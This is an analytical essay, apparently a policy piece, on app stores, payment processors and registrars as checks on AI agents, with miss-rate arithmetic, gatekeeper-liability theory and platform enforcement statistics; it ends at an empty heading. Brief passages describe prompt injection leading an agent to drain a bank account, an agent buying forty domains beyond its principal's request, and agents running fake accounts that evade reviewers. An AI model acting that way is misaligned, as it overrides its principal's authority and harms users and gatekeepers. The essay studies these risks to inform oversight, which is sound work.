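# App stores, payment processors and domain registrars as checks on autonomous AI agents

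## What the gates are and what an AI agent needs from them

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take a series of actions online towards a goal, with little or no human direction of each step. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which deal only with their users, and from conventional programs, which need exact instructions. An agent can also deal with the outside world, such as a flight-booking site, and can work out the steps from a loose request. By 2026 agents could open accounts, pay for services, register domain names and put software online.

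Most of those steps run through a private company that can refuse. An app store can reject a program. A payment processor, which moves money from buyers to sellers, can freeze an account. A registrar, which sells and manages domain names under contract with the coordinating body ICANN, can suspend a name. These companies are gatekeepers because anyone who wants to publish, pay, register or open an account needs their approval. They designed their checks for people and firms, mainly to keep out fraud, spam and malicious software, and it is unclear how well those checks work on agents.

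These checks matter because they do not depend on how a developer trained the agent. Chan and colleagues compare this to road safety, where a country wants traffic lights and speed cameras on its roads as well as training for its drivers.

### Terms

A gate is a check that a gatekeeper applies, such as app review or identity verification (checking that an applicant is a real, named person or firm). Gatekeepers apply admission checks before they grant access, and later checks take the form of monitoring, investigation or removal.

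The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. An agent can have several principals. An employee may run the agent, a manager may review its work and a company may employ them both, and Chan and colleagues think each could bear some of the responsibility. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends dividing responsibility by role in advance, so that nobody has to search for a single decisive actor after something goes wrong. Delegation is a principal's grant of limited authority to an agent, and ideally other parties can verify it.

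How well a gate works depends on its miss rate, which is the share of abusive attempts it lets through, and its false positives, which are the legitimate users or submissions it wrongly refuses or removes. Both matter, because a gatekeeper that refuses everybody has a miss rate of zero. Suppose 10,000 people apply for accounts and 100 of them are fraudsters. A check that stops 90 of the fraudsters has a miss rate of 10%. If it also turns away 2% of the 9,900 honest applicants, it produces 198 false positives, more than two for every fraudster it catches.

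The miss rate also applies to each attempt, and software can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 20 attempts would produce at least one success about 88% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because gatekeepers try to recognize repeat applicants, and how well they do that can matter as much as the check itself.

### One small service, gate by gate

*Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) describes an invented entrepreneur, Sam, who has built a dashboard that shows which sales promotions win long-term customers and decides to sell it as an online service. Suppose Sam also wants a phone app and hands the whole job to an agent.

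An agent first needs an account. When Sam signs up with a registrar in the original story, he gives an email address, a password, contact details and a card number, then types in a code sent to his phone. On other sites he would have to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. These checks control who gets an account, and they are designed for a human applicant with a phone. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, who work at a company called Fewsats, want these barriers lowered for agents, but they concede that the barriers were put up for a good reason, to keep out malicious automation.

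Some gatekeepers have already made it easier for agents to get through. Cloudflare (2026), which runs hosting and network services, announced in April 2026 that agents could open an account with it, buy a domain and deploy code in a single process. Cloudflare now relies on the payment company Stripe to vouch for the user's identity. A human still has to accept the terms of service, and by default the agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider.

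An agent faces quite different payment checks when it buys than when it sells. To buy hosting, it needs only a card or payment token belonging to its principal, whom the bank identified long ago. The eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks* requires US banks to collect a name, an address, an identification number and, for an individual, a date of birth before they open an account. Banks may verify those details "within a reasonable time after the account is opened", and must set the terms on which a customer may use the account in the meantime. A customer can therefore get access before the identity check is complete, even though people usually think of banking as a strict gate.

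Sam's service needs a payment processor's approval as a seller before it can take subscriptions from customers. Banks and processors call identity verification "know your customer". Stripe's *"Know Your Customer" obligations* lists who must be identified, typically the individual who creates the account, the business, and whoever ultimately owns or controls it. For sellers who join through a marketplace or software platform, Stripe's *Identity verification for connected accounts* explains that the platform can collect the minimum at sign-up and ask for more once the seller has been active for some time or has taken a certain volume of payments. If the seller doesn't provide the extra information, Stripe pauses charges or payouts.

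An agent cannot meet any of these requirements in its own name. It has no date of birth or tax number, and as Chan and colleagues note, AI agents are not legal entities. However well it fills in the forms, at this point it needs Sam's legal identity.

The domain is easier to get. According to ICANN's summary of its contract terms, a registrar must verify the customer's email address or telephone number within 15 days of registration. If the customer does not respond, the registrar must verify by hand or suspend the name. A new domain can therefore be live for two weeks before anyone confirms even that the customer's email address works, and that check does little to identify the address's owner.

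Registrars rely more on the later check. Since 5 April 2024, their contracts have required them to act promptly once they have actionable evidence that someone is using a domain for malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), phishing, pharming (covertly redirecting visitors to a fraudulent site), or spam that delivers any of these. In one example from ICANN's *Advisory* on these duties, a five-day-old domain's only page imitates a big bank's login screen, and the registrar investigates and suspends the domain within two business days of the report. That timing is illustrative, and ICANN sets no fixed deadline.

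To get hosting, Sam gives a cloud provider his business and payment details and can then start servers. In Cloudflare's version, the agent receives an API token, a credential that lets software give instructions to a service directly, and can deploy code immediately. The admission check covers the customer and payment, so if the site turns out to be harmful, the host has to deal with it later.

The app listing is the hardest part for an agent, and it has two gates. The first is identity. Apple's *Identity verification* requires an individual developer's legal name, phone number and address, and sometimes a government identification number or an image of a photo ID. A company must supply a D-U-N-S number, a widely used business identifier. If the applicant is not the owner or founder, someone else must confirm the applicant's authority to bind the company to contracts. Enrolling through the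 developer app also requires an account with two-factor authentication and a physical device, which must be a suitable iPhone, iPad or Mac and the same one from start to finish.

The second gate is product review. Under Apple's *App Review*, the company reviews every app and update submitted to its store, and on average it reviews 90% of submissions in less than 24 hours. This is the only point in Sam's chain where a gatekeeper examines the product before release. But Apple's reviewers look for many things besides danger, and over 40% of unresolved issues fall under the guideline on completeness, which covers crashes, placeholder text and missing information. Users can also report an app after release.

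Strict identity gates also block legitimate applicants. In *Apple Developer Program enrollment*, a post on a forum for blind and low-vision users of Apple products, Schwab (2026) described trying to enrol from Austria. The system offered only a driving licence as proof of identity, which a blind person cannot get. Schwab had a valid passport and a national identity card, but the system offered neither option. One complaint is not enough to estimate a rate, but it shows that the design of a form can cause a false positive even when nobody suspects the applicant of anything.

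### Whose agent, and doing what

Suppose a registrar notices that one customer has bought forty domains in an hour, clearly using software. There could be three different explanations.

Sam may have told the agent to buy them for forty local versions of the service. The agent is then acting openly for a known principal, and the gatekeeper's main risk is a false positive. Refusing this customer merely because software filled in the form would prevent no harm, so the gatekeeper needs a way to confirm that Sam authorised the purchase. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a similar aim, which is to trace each action to a particular agent, the person it was acting for and the permission that person had given it.

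The customer may also be a fraudster who uses an agent as a tool. Proof of delegation doesn't help, since the fraudster really did authorise the agent. The gatekeeper faces the old problem of a dishonest customer, made worse by cheap labour. Chan and colleagues cite a man who defrauded the music service Spotify of millions of dollars by generating songs synthetically and streaming them from multiple fake accounts. They also point out that unreliable agents, which put off honest businesses, may not deter a determined criminal much. That seems right, because a scammer can tolerate a tool that fails half the time if each attempt costs almost nothing. Identity checks that are expensive to fool, the linking of accounts that belong together, and quick removal all help against this customer.

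The last possibility is that Sam asked for one domain and the agent bought forty. The agent may have misread the request, or it may have been subject to prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text that the agent reads and follows as an instruction. Chan and colleagues give the example of an attacker who gets an agent to drain its user's bank account this way. Every identity check correctly passes, because Sam is real and did authorise the agent. Better credentials for agents do not prevent this either. The same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so, as *AI Identity* (2026) puts it, a credential that verifies what an agent is "cannot guarantee what it will *do*".

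It helps to limit the damage an agent can do and to have a quick way to reach its principal. Stripe's default spending cap in its arrangement with Cloudflare is one such limit. But the cap applies to each provider separately, so an agent that went wrong at ten of them could still spend $1,000 in a month.

ICANN describes a similar case in which a car dealership franchise's three-year-old domain hosts a phishing page on one franchisee's section of the site, probably because somebody broke in. Suspending the domain would cut off the company's email and every other franchisee, so the registrar writes to the owner instead and sets a date for removing the page. An innocent principal with a misbehaving agent calls for much the same treatment, provided the registrar can tell that the principal is innocent, but forty domains registered in an hour look the same to the registrar in all three cases.

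### Spotting an agent and stopping harm

A gate can be good at detecting that an agent is acting but bad at stopping harm, whoever causes it, or the reverse. People often confuse these two abilities.

Telling agents from people is hard, partly because of how the web is designed. A website sees where a request came from, what the visitor's software reports about itself, and a few things the server can observe, such as the time. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) calls this information inherently imprecise, because the visitor's side controls much of it. Chan and colleagues report that CAPTCHAs tend to be unreliable. They suggest treating faster-than-human activity as a warning sign, but they see a deeper problem in agents writing ordinary programs to interact with sites for them, since it is then unclear what the gatekeeper should detect.

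Even perfect bot detection would stop Sam's honest agent and let a human fraudster through. As Cloudflare puts it, "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." Cloudflare has some reason to say the opposite, because it sells bot detection, but it also had a reason to say this, because nine days later it opened its own sign-up to agents. The argument holds either way, because a website owner wants to know whether traffic is an attack or whether somebody is gaming the adverts, and knowing whether a visitor is human answers neither question.

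A registrar can suspend a fake bank page, and an app reviewer can reject a program that misleads its users, without knowing whether a person or an agent was behind it. Identity checks address harm less directly. They establish that a real person or firm stands behind an account, but that person or firm may still be dishonest. Stripe tells platforms that they must keep monitoring for fraud even after it has verified a seller.

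Detecting agents is still useful. Chan and colleagues suggest that if a malicious program began spreading from agent to agent, a service that could tell agent traffic from human traffic could shut off the agents without interrupting its human customers. A gatekeeper that knows an agent is at work also knows that one customer may act a thousand times in an afternoon, possibly without the principal's knowledge. But a gatekeeper's ability to spot agents is poor evidence of whether it can prevent harm.

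### Activity that meets no gate

Much of what agents do does not involve any of these companies. If somebody runs an AI model on their own computer to write code, sort files or draft a thousand letters, the companies have no account to refuse or submission to review. Much of the public web is open to visitors without an account. A website does not strictly need a hosting company either, since Cloudflare notes that putting one up can be as simple as starting a web server with an internet connection.

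Banks and many online services require users to log in, so an agent's actions there can be traced to somebody's account, but Chan and colleagues found no comparable system for dealings between agents. They also argue that auditing the companies that develop or host agents becomes less effective if many people modify and run their own.

Some gates are too coarse to single out a particular activity. A registrar can suspend a whole domain but not one subdomain, a named section under it such as the franchisee's in ICANN's example. It therefore cannot act only against someone who publishes under another organisation's domain.

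The gates constrain an agent when it needs strangers to pay it or install its app. Sam's agent could write the whole dashboard on a laptop without anyone's permission, but it could not charge a customer's card until a payment company had approved somebody as the seller.

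## When control through an intermediary should work, in theory

The law sometimes enforces a rule through someone other than the person who breaks it. For example, an accountant who refuses to approve false accounts can stop a fraud before any prosecutor hears of it. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) examines when the law should impose liability on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. App stores, payment processors and domain registrars can also refuse to cooperate, although the law often doesn't penalise them for failing to do so.

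Kraakman set four conditions for making a gatekeeper liable. First, the misconduct is serious and practicable penalties can't deter it. Second, the gatekeeper lacks enough reason of its own to step in. Third, it "can and will prevent misconduct reliably", whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could go. Fourth, the law can get it to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost. Kraakman also took into account the friction that gatekeeping creates for innocent people.

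In *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, Zittrain (2006) applied these conditions to companies that carry, host or index other people's material online. He found that American courts and Congress had used such companies as gatekeepers only sparingly. Courts and lawmakers mostly put duties on businesses that already monitored their users, or could do so for their own purposes, and did not make anyone redesign their technology.

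The condition about incentives reflects Kraakman's point that the law has no need to intervene where a company already does the job. Huang's University of Chicago dissertation instead lists existing incentives as a qualification for the role, because the state spends less on disciplining a company that already wants to keep wrongdoers out. For AI agents, whether the incentive is strong enough matters more than where it comes from.

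### Where penalties fail

Punishing the person who causes a harm is normally the cheapest way to prevent it. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, give the example of a fake sex video. A malicious user can refrain from uploading it without spending anything, while a platform has to pay for staff or software to find it. But online the victim often cannot identify the culprit, or the culprit lives abroad or has too little money to pay damages. US prosecutors once dropped charges against Russian entities because the defendants had "no exposure to meaningful punishment". According to MacCarthy (2010), the usual argument for turning to intermediaries is that they can find wrongdoers on the internet, which governments can't easily do.

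A court cannot fine or imprison an AI agent, so any penalty has to fall on a person or a firm. Sam, an entrepreneur whose agent is setting up an online business, is easy to reach and has money to lose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that someone who deploys an agent and keeps the power to configure, constrain and terminate it probably meets the control test that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests a similar rule for those who design, deploy and supervise agents. Such liability would give Sam a reason to cap his agent's budget in advance, so that it could not buy forty domains.

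Ordinary law works less well when nobody meant the harm. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* points out that agents can produce results that no individual programmed or anticipated, which makes it harder to assign fault. A fraudster in another country is also hard to sue, whether or not he uses an agent. The case for relying on gatekeepers is therefore strongest against the fraudster and weakest against Sam, whom ordinary law can already deter.

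### Whether the gatekeeper can tell

Kraakman distinguished three roles that gatekeepers can play, and Zittrain used them to sort online companies. A bouncer turns people away on simple grounds. A chaperone has a long relationship with a client and can judge more complicated conduct. A whistleblower reports suspicions to the authorities. A registrar that sells a name in seconds can hardly be more than a bouncer. A payment processor sees months of transactions and comes closer to a chaperone. Banks are also whistleblowers, because they have to report suspicious customers.

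Intermediaries have more difficulty screening agents, because an agent that misreads its user's instructions still presents the user's real name and card. To catch the mistake, a company would have to know what the user authorised. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes banks that have begun to block other firms' agents from customer accounts because they cannot tell what the customer authorised, which also blocks agents that are following their instructions correctly.

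A gatekeeper's choices about how to run its service partly determine what it can detect. In a 1991 defamation case, an American court treated the online service CompuServe as a passive conduit because it believed the company could not screen uploads. Zittrain says the court was wrong, because new files stayed in a preview area until CompuServe's staff or contractors had looked at them. Spier and Van Loo argue that automated monitoring has since made prevention much more practical, and note that Facebook disables over a billion accounts a year, largely by automated means. That figure does not measure what share of fake accounts Facebook finds.

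No check catches every abusive attempt, and software can retry with little effort. If a check lets each attempt through with probability p, independently of the others, then at least one of n attempts gets through with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With illustrative values of p = 0.05 and n = 20, that probability is 64%. To reduce it to 10%, the gatekeeper would have to cut its miss rate from 5% to about 0.5%, and the wrongdoer could undo much of that improvement by making more attempts.

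Cost limits the number of attempts. If the gatekeeper misses a fraction p of attempts, one success takes 1/p attempts on average, so if each attempt costs c, each success costs c/p. Suppose an attempt costs 25 dollars, roughly what Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) measured in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* for an agent to build and submit a simple app. With a 5% miss rate, each success costs 500 dollars. If the gatekeeper also closes the account after every attempt, and a new one costs, say, 99 dollars, each attempt costs 124 dollars and each success costs 2,480 dollars.

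A scam that earns 1,000 dollars per success is worth running at the lower price but not at the higher one, even though the gatekeeper's reviewers are no better in the second case. To get the same effect from better review alone, they would have to cut the miss rate from 5% to about 1%. Making accounts expensive to replace can therefore make up for a fairly mediocre check. These are averages, so someone who spends 500 dollars on 20 attempts still has a 36% chance of getting nothing.

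The argument here depends heavily on attempts being independent, and the gatekeeper can prevent that. If reviewers always reach the same verdict on the same program, submitting it 20 times gives no better odds than submitting it once. A gatekeeper can go further and link attempts by recognising that the same person or group is behind them.

Suppose that after each failed attempt, the intermediary has probability q of recognising the applicant and blocking all their later attempts. Let S be the applicant's chance of ever succeeding. The applicant can pass on the first attempt, with probability p, or fail without being recognised, with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), and try again with the same chance S. So S = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)S, which gives S = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)). If p is 5% and q is an illustrative 50%, S is about 9.5%, even with unlimited attempts. If q is only 5%, S rises to about 51%.

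Linking submissions also helps after one gets through. If nineteen others were rejected, evidence from any of them may lead an investigator to the one that succeeded. But it is hard to recognise people who can open new accounts for free. Zittrain recalls a man who defamed someone on America Online (AOL), a large internet service of the 1990s, and kept posting new messages as the company deleted the old ones. AOL gave out free trial memberships without checking identity, so barring his account may only have led him to open another.

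A rejection that explains what was wrong helps an honest developer fix an app, but a dishonest one can use it to learn what the reviewer noticed and improve the next attempt. Agents may also make it harder to tell which submissions come from the same developer. If thousands of unrelated customers use the same AI service, their submissions may come from the same servers and contain similar code, so a gatekeeper that treats similarity as proof of common control could wrongly block them all.

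### Whether it will act

Gatekeepers often make money from the people they should refuse. Spier and Van Loo point out that bad actors buy advertising, pay commissions and add to the audience a platform sells to advertisers. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch 2017) describes the same problem among law firms, investment banks and accountants, which depend financially on the clients they monitor and may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing.

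A platform has some reason to protect its own users, because they may leave, but much less reason to protect bystanders. Spier and Van Loo think the case for liability is strongest when bystanders are harmed. For example, the victims of a phishing site have usually never dealt with the registrar that sold the domain, so the registrar doesn't lose them as customers when their savings are stolen.

Legal pressure varies just as much. Huang contrasts HSBC, which paid an $85 million fine over weak monitoring for money laundering and terrorist financing, with Google, which in 2023 escaped liability at the US Supreme Court over terrorists' use of YouTube. Those incentives alone should lead a bank to screen harder than a video site. Voluntary effort can also disappear quickly, as when Twitter cut back its content moderation after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022.

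A platform may have a commercial reason to admit AI agents, because they bring paying customers, but it may also want to exclude competitors' agents in favour of its own. A proposed US law, the AI AGENT Act, would require covered platforms to give authorised agents access on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms, and would prevent them from simply excluding other companies' agents, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Because these platforms could no longer refuse every agent, they would need a way to check which ones are authorised.

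Intermediaries can also cause harm by acting too readily on complaints. When internal emails about flaws in its voting machines leaked, the manufacturer Diebold sent copyright complaints to the organisations hosting them. Swarthmore College made its students take the documents down. The students sued, and Diebold paid 125,000 dollars for knowingly misrepresenting its rights. An agent can write complaints as easily as it can write apps, so a company that removes whatever people complain about may help abusers suppress legitimate material.

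### Whether wrongdoers can go elsewhere

A strict gatekeeper may only send wrongdoers to a laxer one, an effect economists call displacement. Suppose a fraudster spends 25 dollars per attempt at either of two registrars, one of which misses 5% of abusive registrations and the other half. A usable domain then costs 500 dollars on average at the first and 50 at the second, so the fraudster uses the second. If the strict registrar cuts its miss rate to 1%, the fraudster still pays 50 dollars at the other. For anyone free to choose, the cost of abuse is therefore the cost at the laxest gatekeeper that meets their needs, and registrars do differ in strictness in practice.

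The strict registrar's own records would still show little abuse. A fall in abuse at one company is therefore weak evidence of a fall in total abuse unless someone also checks where the abusers went.

Huang adds that if tighter checks put off wrongdoers more than honest customers, each bank has a reason to be slightly stricter than its rival, so that the money launderers go to the rival. The rival does the same, and both end up spending more on checks than society gains from them. This can happen alongside the neglect that Spier and Van Loo describe, so companies may do too much about harms for which they are liable and too little about harms to strangers.

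Displacement requires a real alternative. A fraudster can swap one domain name for another with little loss, but a seller who cannot take cards loses most customers, and relatively few companies can offer card payments. App stores fall in between, depending on how easily users can install software from other places. Zittrain saw the limit of this approach in file-sharing networks that had no central company to sue or shut down. He also worried that the burden would fall on small, law-abiding developers, since big firms could negotiate with publishers and anonymous programmers could ignore the law. Sam is in much the same position if app stores tighten their rules and the people the rules are meant to stop distribute their software some other way.

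Abuse is harder when it requires getting past several gatekeepers. If three gatekeepers each miss 20% of abusive attempts, and their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of attempts get past all three. But if the second and third rely on the first one's identity check, 20% do. *Multiple Gatekeepers* extends the theory to cases like this, where one gatekeeper's power to deter fraud depends on what the others do. Cloudflare's reliance on Stripe to vouch for users saves time, but one mistaken identity check can give an abuser access to both services.

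### What checking costs

Even an accurate check produces many wrong flags when abuse is rare. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a store receives 1,000,000 submissions and 1% are abusive. A check that catches 95% of the abusive submissions and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones produces 9,500 correct flags and 19,800 wrong ones. About two in three flags are wrong because there are 99 honest submissions for every abusive one. For even half the flags to be correct, the store would have to wrongly flag less than 1% of honest submissions.

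Agents could shift these numbers in either direction. The table keeps the same check and changes only who submits.

| Illustrative case | Abusive submissions | Honest submissions | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Abusive submissions passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 990,000 | 9,500 | 19,800 | 500 |
| Honest volume doubles | 10,000 | 1,980,000 | 9,500 | 39,600 | 500 |
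| Abusive volume grows tenfold | 100,000 | 990,000 | 95,000 | 19,800 | 5,000 |

If agents mostly help people like Sam, only 19% of flags are correct, so the check looks worse even though no more abuse gets through. If they mostly help fraudsters, 83% of flags are correct, so the check looks better by that figure alone, even though ten times as much abuse reaches the public.

The harm from wrong flags depends on how the company handles flagged submissions. If a person spends ten minutes on each of the 29,300 flags at the starting point, the work takes about 4,900 hours, or nearly three full-time employees for a year. A large app store can easily afford that, but a small registrar may not be able to. If the company automatically refuses every flagged submission, it saves the wages but turns away 19,800 honest applicants.

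Companies that fear liability tend to remove too much. On his blog The Laboratorium (2023), the law professor James Grimmelmann described an economic model of the trade-off between removing too much and removing too little. Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, weighed the incentives that liability creates against the damage it can do to the market. As Huang summarises it, Hamdani worried that gatekeepers who cannot tell good clients from bad will charge everyone more and drive the good ones away. Some banks have left Caribbean countries rather than risk serving money launderers. Huang argues that such withdrawals take banking away from people who already have trouble getting an account, and that neither the banks nor the rejected customers bear the full cost of the resulting poverty.

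### What agents change and what they leave alone

Agents will probably weaken any check that worked mainly because passing it was tedious. They reduce the work each attempt takes, so one person can make many more attempts. They also act quickly, which matters most where a company grants access first and checks later. If an investigator needs two days to remove a fraudulent site and an agent needs ten minutes to put up another, the removals may never catch up unless the investigator can tell which sites are connected.

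But labour is only part of the deterrent cost. Suppose agents became so efficient that the labour in each attempt fell from 25 dollars to one. At a 5% miss rate, and with no need for a new account, the cost of a success would fall by 96%, from 500 dollars to 20. If each attempt still used up a 99-dollar account, the cost would fall by only about a fifth, from 2,480 dollars to 2,000.

Agents also still need somebody's legal identity and, to move money, somebody's bank account. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that credit cards, insurance and other practical mechanisms of online commerce are likely to handle contract and liability problems better than broad proposals about how to design agents. That is plausible for purchases, where somebody's card has to be charged. These mechanisms help less when an agent uses a free account or needs nothing from a bank.

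Real identities stay scarce only while they are hard to steal, borrow or buy. Legal liability also depends on this. Sam remains liable for what his agent does, however many steps it takes without him, but if the account is in the name of someone who sold their identity for a few dollars, the gatekeeper and the court will both pursue the wrong person.

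## What gatekeepers report about their own screening

Apple and Google publish yearly totals of the apps and accounts they refuse or remove, and both present these very large totals as evidence that their screening works. But neither publishes the share of bad apps and accounts that its screening misses, and the totals aren't enough to calculate it.

### Apple's numbers for 2025

Apple reviewed 9,100,620 App Store submissions in 2025 and rejected 2,093,244 (23%), according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. A submission can be a new app or an update, and a developer may submit the same app several times. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) gives some of the reasons for rejection: over 22,000 submissions had hidden or undocumented features, over 371,000 were spam, copied other apps or misled users, and over 443,000 violated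 privacy rules.

The same two documents give figures for accounts, which split into those Apple refused at the start and those it removed later.

| Apple, 2025 | Refused at admission | Removed later |
|---|---:|---:|
| Customer accounts | 1.1 billion | 40.4 million |
| Developer accounts | 138,000 | 193,000 |
| Apps | 2.09 million submissions | 166,899 apps |

Apple refused about 27 customer accounts for every one it later removed, but it removed more developer accounts than it refused, almost all of them for fraud. This is surprising because the developer programme has the stricter identity check. Perhaps many fraudsters pass that check. But Apple counts 60.6 million registered developers and only 2.2 million apps, so most registered developers have nothing in the store, and some of the removed accounts may never have gone through full enrolment.

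Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that its reviewers had approved as ordinary games or utilities, such as puzzles or calculators, and that developers then altered to commit financial fraud. These apps may have been harmless when reviewed, and a single check before release cannot catch later changes, however good the reviewers are. Apple gives fraud as the reason for 90,608 removals in all. Most of the other removals were part of a clean-up of outdated software, in which Apple took down 72,271 apps.

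### Why the counts give no miss rate

Most rejections have little to do with malice. About 1.35 million of the rejected submissions broke Apple's rules on performance, which cover crashes and unfinished apps. Only 151,159, or 7%, broke the rules on safety. Those rules also cover sexual content, and the rules against spam and copycats come under design, so the safety figure isn't a count of dangerous apps. Apple approved 387,087 submissions after an earlier rejection, many of them presumably from honest developers who had fixed a bug.

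The bigger problem is that the totals include only what Apple caught. Calculating a miss rate would also require the number of abusive apps and accounts that nobody has noticed.

Apple's figures for customer accounts allow a rough estimate of how often its sign-up check misses fraud. Apple caught about 1.14 billion fraudulent accounts in 2025, and 40.4 million of them, or about 3.5%, had already got past sign-up. That would be the check's miss rate if Apple eventually caught every fraudulent account and fraudsters had opened all of them in 2025.

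The true miss rate could be higher or lower than 3.5%. Apple probably did not find every fraudulent account, and if another 100 million went unnoticed, the rate would be 140.4 million out of 1,240.4 million, or about 11%. But some of the 40.4 million accounts Apple deactivated in 2025 must date from earlier years, and others may have belonged to real customers until somebody hijacked them. If half the deactivated accounts were of those kinds, the rate would drop to 1.8%.

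The miss rate also depends on which attempts are counted. A crude script can make millions of attempts that any filter would stop, and each one lowers the rate. Suppose 800 million of Apple's 1.1 billion refusals were like that. That would leave about 340 million more careful attempts, of which 40.4 million, or 12%, got past sign-up. The careful attempts would include any by an AI agent that fills in a form much as a person would, so even an accurate overall miss rate could greatly understate how often such agents get through.

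### Google Play's falling totals

Google's numbers have been falling. heise online's *Google* (2026) gives the figures for 2023 to 2025, and gHacks' *Google Blocked Over 2.3 Million Risky Android Apps in 2024* (2025) gives those for 2022.

| Year | Apps blocked from Google Play | Developer accounts banned | New malicious apps found outside Google Play |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 1.5 million | 173,000 | not given |
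| 2023 | 2.28 million | 333,000 | 5 million |
| 2024 | 2.36 million | 158,000 | 13 million |
| 2025 | 1.75 million | 80,000 | 27 million |

Google (2026) attributes the 2025 totals to its own safety efforts, arguing that developer verification, mandatory pre-review checks and testing requirements are discouraging people from submitting malicious apps.

Choicely's *How Long Does App Review Take?* (2026) explains that anyone who has opened a personal developer account since 13 November 2023 must run a test with 12 testers for 14 days in a row before publishing an app on Google Play. This makes accounts slower and more tedious to replace. Account bans fell by more than half in 2024, but 2023 was a peak, so the drop is smaller when measured from 2022. Google also blocked more apps in 2025 than in 2022.

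The same totals would also fit several other explanations. Honest developers may be breaking fewer rules. Google's pre-review checks warn them about problems such as broken privacy-policy links, and apps they fix in time are never blocked. The number of apps that Google stopped from getting excessive access to users' data fell from 1.3 million to 255,000 in a year, which heise online interprets as better compliance.

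Abusers may instead have moved outside Google's store. Consistent with that, Google found more than five times as many new malicious apps outside the store in 2025 as in 2023. But it was also expanding the scanner that finds them, so part of the increase may come from more scanning.

The most worrying possibility is that Google now misses more bad apps. Suppose developers submitted 2.5 million in 2024, so that Google blocked 2.36 million and missed 140,000. If bad submissions then fell to 1.85 million, blocking 1.75 million would leave 100,000 in the store, and the miss rate would hardly have changed. If developers still submitted 2.5 million, 750,000 would have got through, a miss rate of 30%. Google would report 1.75 million blocked apps in both cases. Nothing suggests that the miss rate is as high as 30%, although heise online notes that banking trojans turned up in the store in August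 2025.

### Sampling what got through

A platform can estimate what it missed by having people review a random sample of live accounts. Meta, which owns Facebook, does this for fake accounts and calls the result prevalence. Facebook's *An Update on How We Are Doing At Enforcing Our Community Standards* (2019) distinguishes prevalence, which describes what the company hasn't identified yet, from the count of removals.

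Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. It acted against 692 million fake accounts in the third quarter and 1.1 billion in the fourth. A year earlier, it had estimated prevalence at 3% in both quarters and acted against 1.1 billion and 1.4 billion accounts. The rise in prevalence and the fall in accounts acted against don't prove that Facebook got worse at stopping fake accounts, because the earlier estimates were shares of monthly users and the later ones were shares of daily users. If fake accounts log in more regularly than real people do, that change alone would raise the percentage.

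Apple and Meta both report a figure of 1.1 billion, but Apple counts accounts it refused to create, while Meta counts only accounts it disabled after they were created. Meta has no full count of refusals. Schultz (2019), then its head of analytics, wrote in *How Does Facebook Measure Fake Accounts?* that "we literally can't know the number of attempts", since Facebook blocks whole ranges of internet addresses from reaching the site. Facebook therefore couldn't calculate a true miss rate for its sign-up check even if it found every fake account.

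Schultz thought removal counts might be "a bad way to look at things", because simple attacks dominate them. If a spammer creates a million accounts from one address and Facebook deletes them within minutes, the total goes up by a million even though nobody saw the accounts.

Meta told the UK Parliament that its automated systems had detected 99.9% of the fake accounts it acted on in the fourth quarter of 2025 before any user reported them. Meta's *Proactive rate* (2023) makes clear that this is a share of the accounts Facebook caught and excludes any it failed to detect. If Facebook caught 1,000 fake accounts, 999 of them before a user complained, and missed another 1,000, it could still report 99.9%.

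Prevalence also has weaknesses. Meta counts personal profiles that people set up for a business or a pet as fake accounts, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, so some of the 5% is harmless. The estimate also depends on what reviewers can recognise. According to The Irish Times' *Does Facebook really know how many fake accounts it has?*, Facebook's reviewers look for names that seem fake and behaviour that seems inauthentic, and the company told investors that it applies "significant judgment". Facebook cut its estimate sharply in 2016 and more than quadrupled it a year later.

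Missed fakes are a bigger worry than sampling error. If reviewers examine 10,000 random accounts and judge 500 to be fake, the estimate is 5%, with a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. But if they recognise only 80% of the fakes and never mistake a real account for a fake, the true figure is 6.25%. If AI agents learn to run more convincing accounts, reviewers will recognise fewer of them, and measured prevalence could fall while the real number of fakes rises.

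Changes in how reviewers label samples can also shift the estimate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to better training for the people who label the samples. Meta also plans to use AI in these measurements, which will make them harder to compare with earlier years. *Fake accounts on social media, epistemic uncertainty and the need for an independent auditing of accounts* (2023) starts from Elon Musk's dispute with Twitter over whether fewer than 5% of its users were fake. It calls for outsiders to check such estimates, which seems right when the company that makes the estimate also uses it to sell advertising.

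Apple and Google could sample their stores in the same way, but their annual figures include no such estimate. Sampling would take more work than at Facebook if malicious apps are rare. If 0.1% of the apps in Apple's store were malicious, or about 2,200, a random sample of 3,000 apps would still contain none about 5% of the time. Reviewers would also need to examine each app much more thoroughly than they did the first time, since they had already approved it.

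### More apps to review

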